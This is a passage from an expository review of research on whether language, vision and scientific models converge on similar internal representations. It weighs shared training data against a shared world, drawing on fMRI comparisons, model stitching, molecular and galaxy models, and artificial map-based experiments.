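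The satellite and cell images lack much of what everyday photographs have in common, such as an eye-level viewpoint and a familiar subject, like a dog, in the centre. The improvement these models gained from training therefore can't come from popular web subjects or photographers' habits. A plausible cause is shared physical regularities, for example that objects have edges and that neighbouring points often belong to the same object.

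The training objective could also explain the models' similarity to the brain. All three models learned by the same method, which might produce some brain-like features from almost any structured images. The comparison with untrained networks can't rule this out, but training a fourth copy on artificial patterns could help test it. If that copy matched early visual areas just as well, we could infer little about the world from the match.

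The lower scores of the satellite and cell models are also hard to interpret. Both models were tested on everyday photographs, which were unlike their training images but familiar to the people in the scanner. Satellite images may also be less varied than everyday ones, and the experiment controlled for the number of training images but not their variety. The shared-world explanation also predicts a poor match for subjects missing from a model's training images, such as faces for the satellite model.

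### Matching different people's brains

To judge how close a model comes to a brain, it helps to know how similar brains are to each other. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested this using fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had viewed up to 10,000 photographs. Their method matches people's recordings without using any picture that two of them had both seen:

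1. A separate encoder for each person turns brain activity into a vector. It learns to give similar vectors when the same person sees the same picture again.
2. The mini-vec2vec method, which Dar developed for text encoders, finds a rotation between each pair of people's vectors.
3. The researchers combine these rotations to place all eight people in one shared space.
4. They test the result on 515 other pictures that everyone had seen. One person's vector for a picture should be closest to another person's vector for the same picture.

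They also mapped vision models' vectors to each person's brain vectors, this time using matched pictures. The table gives the best model's result for each kind of map.

| Comparison | Average rank of the correct picture | Correct picture ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 258 | 0.2% |
| Two people, separate rotation for each pair | 2.7 | 78% |
| Two people, one shared space | 2.1 | 82% |
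| Two people, linear map learned from matched pictures | 1.6 | 89% |
| Model and person, rotation learned from matched pictures | 13.3 | 29% |
| Model and person, more flexible linear map | 5.9 | 51% |

Two people see different things throughout their lives, yet a rotation is enough to match many of their brain responses. This is strong evidence that learners can develop similar representations without learning from the same examples. But human brains share a biological design, so two people are more like networks with the same architecture than independently designed models. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues add that they used the same type of encoder for everyone and haven't separated the encoder's effect from that of the brains.

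Models resemble brains less than brains resemble each other, even though the researchers used matched pictures to align the models. The flexible map worked better than the rotation, so the models contain more information about brain responses than their geometry alone suggests. As with stitching, a map can convert one representation into another even when the two are arranged differently.

### Brains and photographers

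Shared documents can't explain the resemblance between models and brains, except for web pictures that people in the scanner may have seen before. The resemblance could still come from shared human interests, because people photograph things they look at, and their brains learn from what they look at. A model trained on web photographs and a human brain may therefore both have learned a lot about faces, food and dogs, and little about things people rarely look at, such as the undersides of tables.

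The test pictures have the same bias toward things people often photograph. The fMRI recordings in both studies come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which uses photographs from a collection called COCO. If models and brains differ mainly in how they represent things people rarely photograph, these tests would miss most of the difference. Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday images work best because they resemble what human brains are exposed to.

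So far, the evidence for a shared world that doesn't depend on human interests mostly concerns early vision. Models trained on satellite or cell images can come to resemble early visual areas without photographs of everyday life. But these results don't show that a model would learn to place dogs nearer to cats than to jellyfish without such photographs, because neither kind of image shows those animals in any detail. As of 2026, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes it as an open question whether vision models mainly share concepts, such as object categories, or simpler properties, such as edges and colours.

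Street-view images could help test whether photographers' choices are the main reason models learn similar representations. A camera on a car records whatever it passes, although people still choose the roads. Researchers could train one model only on street views and another on the same number of photographs that people took of similar streets. If both models arranged cars, trees and dogs in the same way, photographers' choices could not be the main reason. If the arrangements differed, the researchers would have to check whether the two collections showed the same things equally often.

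## Comparing models that learn from different kinds of data

A model that learns only from text and a model that learns only from pictures have no training examples in common. If both place "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "jellyfish", shared training examples can't be the reason. Such agreement is therefore the strongest argument against the strict form of the shared-data explanation.

The usual reply is that the same people supply the pictures and the text. Someone who writes a blog post about walking the dog, for example, may add a photograph of the walk. If a text corpus includes the words and an image dataset includes the photograph, the two models learn from different parts of the same post. Even if they learn from different posts, dogs and parks can appear together in both datasets because people write about dogs in parks and photograph them there.

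This reply is less convincing where people write about one aspect of a subject and photograph another. For example, they may write about jellyfish because of their sting but photograph them for their beauty. A more direct test would be to train a vision model on the pictures from one set of web pages, one language model on the text of those pages, and another on the text of different pages about the same subjects. If it matters that people post words and pictures together, the first language model's representations should be more similar to the vision model's than the second's are.

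### How language reaches vision models

Some vision models learn from language as well as pictures, so their agreement with language models is weaker evidence.

| Vision model | What it learns to do | How language can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match pictures with their captions | Through the captions |
| ImageNet classifiers | Name what a picture shows | Through the names of the categories |
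| DINOv2 | Represent different views of one picture alike | Through the choice of pictures, many of which resemble ImageNet's |
| MAE and BEIT | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | Through the choice of pictures, if they come from ImageNet |

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, measured how much this matters. They extended model stitching to two kinds of data by connecting vision models to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. A single linear map turned a picture's vectors into vectors that GPT-J received in place of words. They trained this map on about three million captioned pictures and left the vision models and GPT-J unchanged. GPT-J then continued the phrase "A picture of".

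The caption scores below are higher when a caption uses the same informative words as captions written by people. The last column comes from a separate test with 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

| Vision model | Caption score | Captions that named the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 43.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 (category labels) | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT (pictures alone) | 18.9 | 13% |
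| BEIT, trained further on category labels | 45.3 | – |
| NF-ResNet-50, untrained | 5.0 | 0.4% |

BEIT's result shows that an image model trained without captions or labels can learn something useful to a language model. When captions generated from BEIT's vectors named the wrong animal, that animal shared on average 62% of the listed properties, such as claws or stripes, with the right one. The figures for NF-ResNet-50 and CLIP were 68% and 59%. BEIT's vectors conveyed roughly what kind of animal a picture showed but usually not which one. BEIT did worse on questions about pictures. With four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% correctly using BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no picture.

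The fourth row is the most informative about the cause. BEIT was trained further on the same collection of pictures, now with category labels, and its caption score more than doubled, so the gain must come from the labels. The labels mark where people draw the line between a squirrel and a rabbit, and language models learn the same distinctions from text. This part of the agreement therefore comes from shared human categories, not from shared documents or from the world alone.

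As with other stitching results, this one shows that the models are compatible but not that they have similar kernels. The map also learned from matched pictures and captions, but the untrained network's low scores show that the map alone can't explain the trained networks' higher scores. The comparison between vision models isn't entirely fair, because each picture became 2 vectors for NF-ResNet-50, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT.

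A 2024 study by Maniparambil and co-authors, cited by Huh and colleagues, found less dependence on language. In that study, well-trained vision models resembled language models whether they learned from captions, labels or pictures alone. In Huh and colleagues' own experiment, however, CLIP, which learns from captioned images, matched language models best.

### More detailed captions

If pictures and captions agree only partly because captions leave things out, more complete captions should raise the agreement. Huh and colleagues tested this with the Densely Captioned Images dataset, which pairs photographs with long descriptions. They had a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, summarise each description at several lengths, keeping as much visual information as it could. They compared vision models' vectors for the pictures with language models' vectors for the summaries. Average neighbour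 overlap rose with summary length.

The pictures and the trained models stayed the same, so the increase in similarity must come from the captions. This increase supports the view that missing information limits similarity. But longer captions also contain more words to average over, which could make a language model's vector less noisy. Padding the short captions with irrelevant sentences to the length of the long ones would help separate the two effects.

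The result doesn't strongly favour either explanation, because a fuller caption describes more of the world but also mentions more subjects that both models may have learned about from the web. The result does count slightly against the idea that agreement depends on the habits of people who caption web pictures, since few people would post such a thorough description with a photograph.

### Directions between concepts

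Shang and colleagues compared 44 models: 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They asked whether the direction from one input to another is the same in two models, rather than which inputs are neighbours.

In the invented example with dogs and jellyfish, the step from "cat" to "dog" is (0, −1) in model A and (1, 0) in model B. The quarter turn that maps A's vectors onto B's turns A's step into B's, so after the turn the two steps point in the same direction and their cosine similarity is 1.

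To prepare real models for comparison, the researchers reduced each vector to 500 numbers and rescaled each model's vectors so that they varied equally in every direction. They fitted one rotation for each pair of models on 10,000 inputs and tested it on 10,000 others. They used Flickr photographs and their captions to compare single inputs, and the average vector of each ImageNet category's members to compare concepts.

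| Pair of models | Single pictures or captions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| A language model and a vision model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

A cosine similarity of 0.91 means the two directions are about 24 degrees apart, and 0.49 means about 61 degrees. In 500 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so even 0.49 is far above chance. Averaging probably raises the concept scores because it removes details such as a photograph's background.

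Shang and colleagues emphasise that directions agree better than positions. The concept scores for positions were 0.36 for language pairs, 0.41 for vision pairs and 0.25 across the two, all much lower than the 0.91 for directions. But they added each model's average vector back before comparing positions, and two models' averages can differ for reasons unrelated to any particular input. Directions aren't affected by this, because subtracting one input's vector from another's removes the average. If they had left the averages out, positions should have agreed about as well as directions do.

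The scores also depend on how the vectors are prepared. Using 20 numbers per vector instead of 500 raised agreement on single inputs from 0.45 to 0.69 for pairs of vision models and from 0.31 to 0.43 for mixed pairs of vision and language models. Agreement was still highest for pairs of language models and lowest for mixed pairs.

### Three arguments about shared data

Shang and colleagues give three reasons to think that shared training data isn't the whole cause.

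The training data of language models and vision models have little direct overlap. This is evidence against shared documents as the reason their representations are similar, but shared web data could still explain the similarity in a looser sense.

A large CLIP model and a small MAE model, which have very different training sets, had a similarity score of 0.38 on single pictures, compared with an average of 0.45 for pairs of vision models. The two models also differ in size and training objective, so the difference in data may account for only part of the gap. Without a ceiling for comparison, nobody can calculate what share of the similarity remains when the training data differ.

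The last argument is that untrained networks have near-zero similarity. This is not evidence for or against the shared-data explanation, because similarity would also come from training if shared data were the cause.

Among vision models in the study with the same training objective, the choice of dataset made little difference to the scores. This counts against shared documents as the explanation, though most large image datasets come from the web. Llama3-8B's agreement score was 0.306 with DINO, which learns without captions, and 0.311 with CLIP, which learns from them. Captions therefore can't be the main reason for this agreement.

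That seems to conflict with the results for GPT-J, where a model trained on captions did far better than one trained on pictures alone, but the tests measure different things. Two randomly chosen photographs usually differ in broad ways, as a beach differs from a kitchen, and a model can represent such differences without captions. Labels and captions help much more with naming the right animal, because that requires finer distinctions.

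### What lowers agreement from 0.91 to 0.49

The difference between text and pictures probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.91 and 0.49, because two vision models agree on concepts at only 0.73 although both learn from pictures. The vision models had six different types of training, while the language models all learned from text in similar ways and largely from overlapping web sources. The language models' agreement of 0.91 could reflect shared data, similar objectives or both.

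A rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose that each model's vectors combine a part shared by all models of its modality with a part unique to that model. Even if the shared parts were identical for language and vision, agreement between the two would be at most √(0.91 × 0.73) ≈ 0.82. The measured 0.49 is 60% of that limit. For single pictures and captions, the limit is √(0.73 × 0.45) ≈ 0.57, and the measured 0.31 is 54% of it.

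On these assumptions, differences among vision models account for the drop from 0.91 to 0.82, and the larger drop from 0.82 to 0.49 comes from comparing text models with vision models. That comparison changes several things at once. Pictures show shapes that writers rarely describe, text contains facts that no picture shows, and the two kinds of model have different objectives and training examples.

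Differences in what text and pictures record are more likely to be the main cause of this larger drop than differences in objective. DINO and CLIP scored almost the same, which suggests that training on captions barely brought a vision model closer to Llama. The caption-length experiment also supports this explanation. To separate the effect of information from that of the objective, researchers could train one model on text and another on pictures with the same task, such as filling in hidden parts, and compare them with models trained on other tasks.

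### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models can be trained without any web data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space and predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. Others learn from molecules written as strings of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. The comparison also included three general language models trained on internet text.

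The models received up to 50,000 structures from each of several databases. The main score was a version of CKA that counts a pair of structures only if one is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.

The most informative comparison is between string models and a family of atom-position models called Orb. The string models learned from PubChem and ZINC, which are databases of molecules, and the Orb models learned from databases of inorganic materials. The two groups shared no training database and had different inputs and tasks. Yet on small organic molecules, their similarity was higher than the highest values Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models.

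Shared documents or web pages cannot explain this agreement. However, the test molecules have at most nine atoms other than hydrogen, and each molecule's string contains nearly all the information needed to work out its structure. Two models could agree on many neighbours by representing simple properties such as the number of oxygen atoms. These properties are still facts about the world, but they are much simpler than the shared model of reality that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis describes.

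General language models also resembled the string models when given molecules as strings, but this is weaker evidence because the internet contains a lot of chemistry. Protein models that take sequences resembled those that take three-dimensional structures nearly twice as strongly as the most similar such pairs did for small molecules. However, several of the protein models had learned from both sequences and structures.

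### How far the scientific training data overlap

The atom-position models are much less independent of one another. Of the 34 in the study, 30 learned from at least one of three materials databases: MPtrj, sAlex and OMat24. The last two are related because sAlex is a selection from a larger database called Alexandria, and OMat24 extends Alexandria with distorted versions of its structures.

The energies in these databases also come from calculations rather than measurements. Scientists computed them with density functional theory, an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics. If the method makes the same error throughout a database, every model trained on that database can learn the error, much as models trained on web data can all learn the same human habits.

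This overlap complicates the study's main evidence for convergence. On structures from OMat24, models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to UMA Medium, the most accurate model. But UMA was trained on OMat24, so other models trained on that dataset should both predict its energies well and resemble UMA. Differences in data can't explain all of the trend, because it also appeared within families of models that shared a training set. However, larger models may learn the same data more thoroughly.

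MACE-OFF is an exception that suggests the training data matter a great deal. It learned from SPICE, a database of organic molecules, and was accurate on small molecules, but its representations had little similarity to those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. Its representations also differed from those of MACE-MP, which has a very similar architecture but learned from inorganic materials.

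### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

Edamadaka and colleagues also compared how the models represent familiar and unfamiliar structures. For most atom-position models, materials from OMat24 were familiar, while the larger, more complex molecules in the OMol25 database were not.

On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on MPtrj. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture were more alike than models with the same training data.

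The researchers also used a score called information imbalance. For each structure, it takes the nearest neighbour in model A and finds where that neighbour ranks by distance in model B. With N structures,

information imbalance from A to B ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B

The score is near 0 if nearest neighbours in representation A are also very close in representation B, and near 1 if their ranks in B are random. On familiar materials, the weaker models had high scores, meaning they had learned different things. On unfamiliar molecules, almost all models predicted energies poorly but had low scores, because their representations lacked the same details.

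A high similarity score on unfamiliar inputs doesn't always show that models have learned about the same world. Researchers also need to check that the representations contain correct information about those inputs. On familiar materials, the training set affects similarity, as the shared-data explanation predicts. But models trained on one database share both structures and a method of calculation, so it is harder to tell which of the two caused the effect.

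Edamadaka and colleagues also found that different models needed a similar number of dimensions to describe the same database, about 5 for the small molecules and 10 for OMat24. This is weak evidence of convergence, because two representations can have the same number of dimensions and still encode different information.

### Galaxies

Astronomy provides unfamiliar images whose contents scientists can check. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies, using images from the James Webb Space Telescope and two ground-based surveys, as well as spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength.

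Only one family of image models, AstroPTv2, trained substantially on galaxy images. Several others trained on ImageNet, which has no galaxy category. CLIP and other models trained on web images may have had some photographs of galaxies in their training data.

To measure what the models represented, the researchers fitted linear formulas that predicted three physical properties from a model's vectors: a galaxy's mass in stars, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates its distance. They defined a model's "physics performance" as the share of variation in these properties that the formulas explained. Physics performance rose with model size, and AstroPTv2 did no better than the general trend. So models can represent real properties of galaxies without being trained on them.

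The researchers then used calibrated scores to compare two instruments' records of the same galaxies. Models that performed better on physics had higher neighbour overlap, but CKA, which measures overall geometry, mostly showed no such trend. This fits the view of Gröger and colleagues that models converge more on neighbours than on overall geometry.

When one model processes images from two telescopes, agreement may only mean that it responds consistently to the same galaxy. The comparison between images and spectra is stronger evidence because a separate model, Specformer, learned only from spectra. Overlap again rose with the image model's physics performance, but only slightly. An increase of 0.1 in the share of variation explained was associated with about half a percentage point more overlap. Between images from the Webb telescope and one of the ground surveys, the same increase was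 associated with about six points more.

Shared documents can't explain the agreement between images and spectra, and photographers' habits are an unlikely cause. The agreement could rest on simple properties that both instruments record, such as how bright or red a galaxy is. There is some evidence that physical properties matter, because in 21 pairs of image models, removing the directions that predicted three physical properties lowered the models' similarity every time, while removing random directions didn't.

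The DINOv3 models didn't follow the trend. Larger ones became more similar to their teacher, the model they had been distilled from, but less similar to other families. On ground-based images, for example, overlap with the teacher rose from 25% to 29% between the smallest and the largest student, while average overlap with the other families fell from 24% to 15%. After finding this, Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of most later tests, so the correlations describe only the remaining families.

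### What remains of each explanation

Shared documents can't be the general cause of similarity, because they don't account for agreement between language models and vision models, between string models and models of crystals, or between models of galaxy images and models of spectra. They may still make models that learn from the same kind of data more alike, as the results for the materials models suggest. They could also explain part of the 0.91 similarity between language models.

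Shared web data may still cause some of the agreement between text and pictures, because people choose both. But it can't explain the scientific results that don't involve web-trained models. In the BEIT experiment, labels alone greatly improved a vision model's match with language, which gives human categories a larger role than either explanation usually does.

These comparisons support the shared-world explanation most, but mainly for broad or simple structure. Language and vision models agree with each other much less than models of either kind agree among themselves, and representations of galaxy images and spectra are only weakly similar. All these models also learned about the same world, so none of the experiments tests whether similarity disappears when the facts change but the ways of describing them stay the same, which researchers can test only in artificial worlds.

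## Artificial worlds in which world and data can be varied separately

Researchers can alter real data while the world stays the same, as Karkada and colleagues did when they deleted the co-occurrences of months from Wikipedia's statistics. They can't change the world while keeping the way people write about it the same, which would take something like an encyclopedia from a planet without seasons, written in the way we write ours. Switching to a different real corpus usually changes both the facts and the way people describe them.

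In an artificial world, the experimenter sets the facts and then chooses a rule that turns them into training data. The experimenter can change either the facts or the rule while keeping the other fixed.

### One map and seven kinds of question

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a world from a map:

1. The world is the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city has a random number as its name, so the name gives no clue to the position.
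2. The data are questions with exact answers, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". There are seven tasks: the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle and the area formed by three cities, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines between cities cross.
3. Small transformers with six layers learn to predict these lines character by character. They never receive the coordinates.
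4. Park takes each city's vector from the fifth layer and calculates CKA between models.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. Distance questions produced thin threads, angle questions a curved sheet, and compass questions separate clusters. A linear formula could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these models. The exception was the crossing task, which models failed to learn alone but learned alongside any other task.

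| Training of the two models | Lowest CKA |
|---|---|
| One task each, different tasks (without crossing) | 0.48 |
| Two tasks each, different combinations | 0.84 |
| Two tasks each, same combination, different random seeds | 0.89 |

CKA averaged about 0.85 in the later layers between models that had each learned two or three tasks but had no task in common. These models had no training lines in common, so shared documents can't explain their similarity. With about 4,500 cities and 256 numbers per vector, chance would give a CKA of at most about 0.06. The same architecture and city names also contribute little, because the failed crossing models had both and their CKA with the other models was near zero.

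The shared map is the most likely cause of the similarity. If the questions use cities chosen at random, how often a city appears doesn't depend on where it is, so the models must learn positions from the answers. But a shared map isn't enough, because the models trained on a single task organised the cities differently, even though most of them answered their questions well.

Park takes this as partial support for the argument that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. But models trained on two tasks also learned from twice as many different lines as models trained on one, because each task had a million lines, even though every model processed 42 million lines in total. Training a model on two million lines of one task would separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more varied data. Park also tested only one architecture and one modality, so the experiment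 can't show that different kinds of network would converge.

Park's data also differ from web data in that every answer is a correct measurement and the obvious answers are included.

### Adding cities to a finished map

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and took a model that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on 100,000 questions of one type that involved the new cities. When the questions were about angles, the model could then use the new cities in the other tasks too, but when they were about distances, it could use them only for distances.

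Training on two tasks at once often worked less well than training on the better of the two alone when one of the tasks was distance, though it should have worked at least as well. A linear formula fitted to the ordinary cities also misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much when the further training included distance questions. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed the new cities as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors.

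Models trained only on the distance task also differed most from the rest. Park suggests that tasks like this lead a network to store new cities outside the map it has already formed, but does not identify the mechanism. Two models can therefore converge on similar representations of everything they first learned and still represent the same new fact differently, which a similarity score based only on the old facts would miss.

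### Limits set by architecture

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks of more than one architecture to predict the next step of a walker on a square grid. The walker must finish at a set point after 20 steps. In one version it returns to its start, in another it ends at either of two points, and in a third it returns to its start while avoiding blocked squares.

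Just after the attention step, well-trained transformers from different versions had a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97, as high as for two transformers trained on the same version. At this stage their vectors mostly encoded the walker's position and the time, which mean the same in all three versions. After that, the networks used this information to make predictions for their own version, and similarity dropped, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43. Part of the early similarity may come from the architecture, because even untrained attention tends to average its inputs fairly evenly, and the walker's average movement is enough to find its position.

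Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, predicted the walks equally well. A linear formula could recover the position from their vectors, but position accounted for only part of the variation in those vectors. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, report that transformers and recurrent networks learn the same geometry. This is compatible with the grid result, because they tested whether a linear formula could recover the geometry, and the recurrent networks on the grid pass that test too. Two networks can contain the same information and still have different kernels, as with model stitching.

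*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. The networks had the same design but received their input from different pretrained image models. During training, those that used the vision transformers MAE and SigLIP became more similar to a reference network in most of the five environments, while the one that used a ResNet stayed different. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet version was also much less capable, succeeding in 26% of attempts at a pushing task, compared with 68–90% for the others.

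### Separate samples of the same world

Models with the same architecture can differ even when they are trained on samples from the same world, because each learns the chance patterns in its own sample. Umar and Laio (2026) calculated the size of this effect for a simple linear network in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. Each example has d input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. The weights are the facts of this world. Two networks each learn from their own n examples.

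Let α = n/d, and let SNR be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the two networks' representations is

SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

With an SNR of 10, this gives:

| Examples per input number (α) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 |
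| 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.99 |

Near α = 1, each network is just flexible enough to fit its own noise exactly, and the noise swamps what the two have in common. Umar and Laio also found a similar dip in nonlinear networks and with real data.

If α is above 1, two of these linear networks trained on the same sample would agree perfectly, because they would learn the same noise. Sharing documents would therefore raise their correlation by 0.50 at α = 1.1 but by only 0.01 at α = 11. Larger networks may behave differently, but the calculation is a reason to repeat any comparison with several amounts of data. If the effect of sharing documents fades as the data grow, it probably comes from shared noise.

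### When two kinds of data share only some facts

A photograph and its caption each contain information that the other lacks. In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) controlled how much information two modalities shared by building artificial examples from random features with the value 0 or 1. Some features appeared in both modalities and others in only one. A label depended on eight features, and the researchers varied how many of the eight were unique to one modality. They could also pass the second modality through a fixed network that scrambled its form without losing information.

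Separate networks learned to predict the label from each modality. As more of the relevant features became unique to one modality, the highest CKA that any pair of networks reached fell. Deeper networks could undo the scrambling and become more similar when the modalities shared most of the relevant information, but depth helped much less when the modalities shared less of it.

When both modalities contained all eight features, networks that predicted the label better were also more similar. As the number of unique features grew, the typical correlation between similarity and performance fell towards zero, and with more than three unique features it was sometimes negative. Deeper networks predicted the label better throughout, so networks can improve without converging.

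Real recordings gave a similar contrast. For pictures of digits paired with spoken digits, the correlations between similarity and performance were 0.94 and 0.97. For videos in which networks had to detect emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also repeated the comparison of Wikipedia pictures and captions after deleting random letters and replacing random pixels with noise. Similarity fell as the damage increased. With 5% damage, better language models were more similar to DINOv2, but with 25% this relation disappeared. This is weaker evidence about unique information, because deleting letters only removes information from a caption and makes it unlike normal text.

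These results fit Huh and colleagues' expectation that similarity is limited when two inputs carry different information. They also support Efros's objection that Wikipedia's pictures and captions are a favourable case. If similarity rises with models' ability mainly when two kinds of data contain the same information, a trend found on matched pairs may not hold for most of what people see and write.

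The experiment can't separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world, because both networks learned the same labels. Labels alone can improve the match between two models, as they did with BEIT.

### The same examples in a different order

Two networks can differ even after learning from the same examples. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received identical training on all ten digits.

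In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached matching accuracy, which Mutlu defined as at least 97% for both and a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. Their representations still differed, with a history score (1 minus the average CKA of two layers) of 0.139, and the networks disagreed on about 3% of test pictures.

More training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that continued for 50,000 updates, the average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, though five pairs are too few to establish a rise. In another test, both stages contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the pictures were rotated, and the score was 0.162.

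The networks had learned much the same information. New linear classifiers trained on 500 labelled examples per digit worked almost equally well on either network's vectors. Changing the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) lowered the long-run score from 0.155 to 0.115, so the persistence depends partly on the network's design.

So neither a shared world nor shared documents guarantees identical representations. It is less clear how much the order of the training data matters. Networks that differ only in their random seeds also have a CKA below 1, and without that comparison it is hard to say whether 0.139 is large. MNIST is a very simple dataset, and large language models usually train on mixed data rather than on one half of their subjects before the other.

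### Different worlds behind the same data

None of these experiments trains models on different facts described in the same way. The earlier example with bananas and apples shows why this case matters. The writers in that example preferred unusual fruit, which made all four combinations of fruit and colour equally common in the text. The text would have the same proportions in a second world with 250 fruits of each combination and writers without that preference.

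A model trained on text from the first world and one trained on text from the second should be as similar as two models trained on text from the same world, because nothing in training distinguishes the two worlds.

Research on networks that predict changing scenes has reached the same conclusion. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that different hidden mechanisms can fit the same observations perfectly but produce different outcomes under other conditions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a related limit. If an unseen current pushes a boat, records of what happened can't by themselves determine where the boat would have gone if it had steered differently in the same current.

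Riechers and colleagues come closest to testing this case. They trained networks on sequences of symbols from three artificial processes. One process can be described compactly with a single quantum bit, whereas an ordinary machine with hidden states would need infinitely many states to produce the same sequences. The networks' vectors matched the compact description, although the data contained no information about what kind of machine had produced the sequences. Riechers and colleagues didn't compare two physically different sources, but networks would presumably learn the same geometry from both if the sequences had the same statistics.

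### A design that crosses world and data

Models trained on data with identical statistics should be similar even if the worlds behind the data differ, so a useful test needs worlds whose facts differ but whose data are otherwise similar. An experimenter could create such worlds from Park's cities by randomly reassigning the original positions among the city names. The answers would have the same overall range of distances and angles, but each city would have new neighbours.

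The experimenter would also define two ways of describing the world. One might use mainly questions about distances and angles and mention some cities ten times as often as others. The other might use questions about directions and areas and mention different cities most often. Each model would learn from its own set of questions. The similarity between two models that differ only in their random seeds would serve as the ceiling.

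| Map | Habits of description | If shared documents cause the similarity | If shared samples of the web cause it | If a shared world causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Low | High | High |
| Same | Different | Low | Low | High |
| Shuffled | Same | Low | Much of it stays | Low |
| Shuffled | Different | Low | Low | Low |

Park's models with no tasks in common partly test what happens when the map stays the same but the patterns in the data change. Their CKA of about 0.85 favours the view that a shared world makes representations similar. But their data differed only in the questions asked, not in which cities the questions mentioned most often. The reverse case, in which the map is shuffled but the patterns in the data stay the same, remains untested. Models trained on the original and shuffled maps could still have similar representations if both separated often-mentioned cities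 from rarely mentioned ones, even though they had learned different maps.

Shuffling cities only within their continents would make the test more precise. If models learn the facts, they should still agree on which continent a city belongs to but no longer on its nearest neighbours.

The design would also need at least two architectures, a second modality such as drawn maps, and untrained networks for comparison. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that untrained vision models can share some structure when they receive the same images, though this structure differs strongly from the structure that trained models share.

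Researchers can approximate part of the design with real data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) used the same recipe to train models on several corpora. Three of these contain the same functions, written in C, assembly code and binary respectively, so the content stays the same while its form changes.

The outcome of the crossed design would depend on how strong the experimenter made the habits. With no bias, similarity would probably follow the map, and with extreme bias it might follow the habits. Researchers should therefore increase the bias in steps to find the point at which similarity begins to follow the habits. They could then compare that point with biases measured in real writing, such as the preference for mentioning green bananas over yellow ones.

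## What follows under each explanation

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best separate the two explanations, so people who use and study AI models have to make decisions without knowing which is right. Some of these decisions depend heavily on the answer, while others would be the same under either explanation.

### Whether agreement between models is confirmation

Suppose three language models all say that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If each model learned this from different evidence, their agreement makes the answer more credible. If all three learned it from the same pages, the second and third answers add little, as when three newspapers print the same agency report.

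If three models all correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital, their agreement doesn't show whether they learned from shared web data, because models that learned from separate evidence would also agree. Shared mistakes are more informative. If all three answer Sydney, they may have learned from web pages that make this mistake. But models that had learned a lot about Australia, though not its capital, might also guess Sydney independently because it is the country's largest city.

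Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared data produces shared mistakes. They trained small models to predict facts about individuals, such as credit risk or employment, from financial or census records. Their measure divides the share of people every model gets wrong by the share expected if the models made mistakes independently. For example, if two models are each wrong for 10% of people and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong for 1% of people. If both are wrong for 3%, the ratio is 3.

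The experiment compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from their own sample of the same dataset. Sharing a sample usually raised the ratio, although the models' individual error rates hardly changed. The difference disappeared as the samples grew. This fits Umar and Laio's calculation, in which two networks trained on the same small sample learn the same noise. Because all the samples came from the same source, the experiment tests the strict form of the shared-data explanation but not the looser one.

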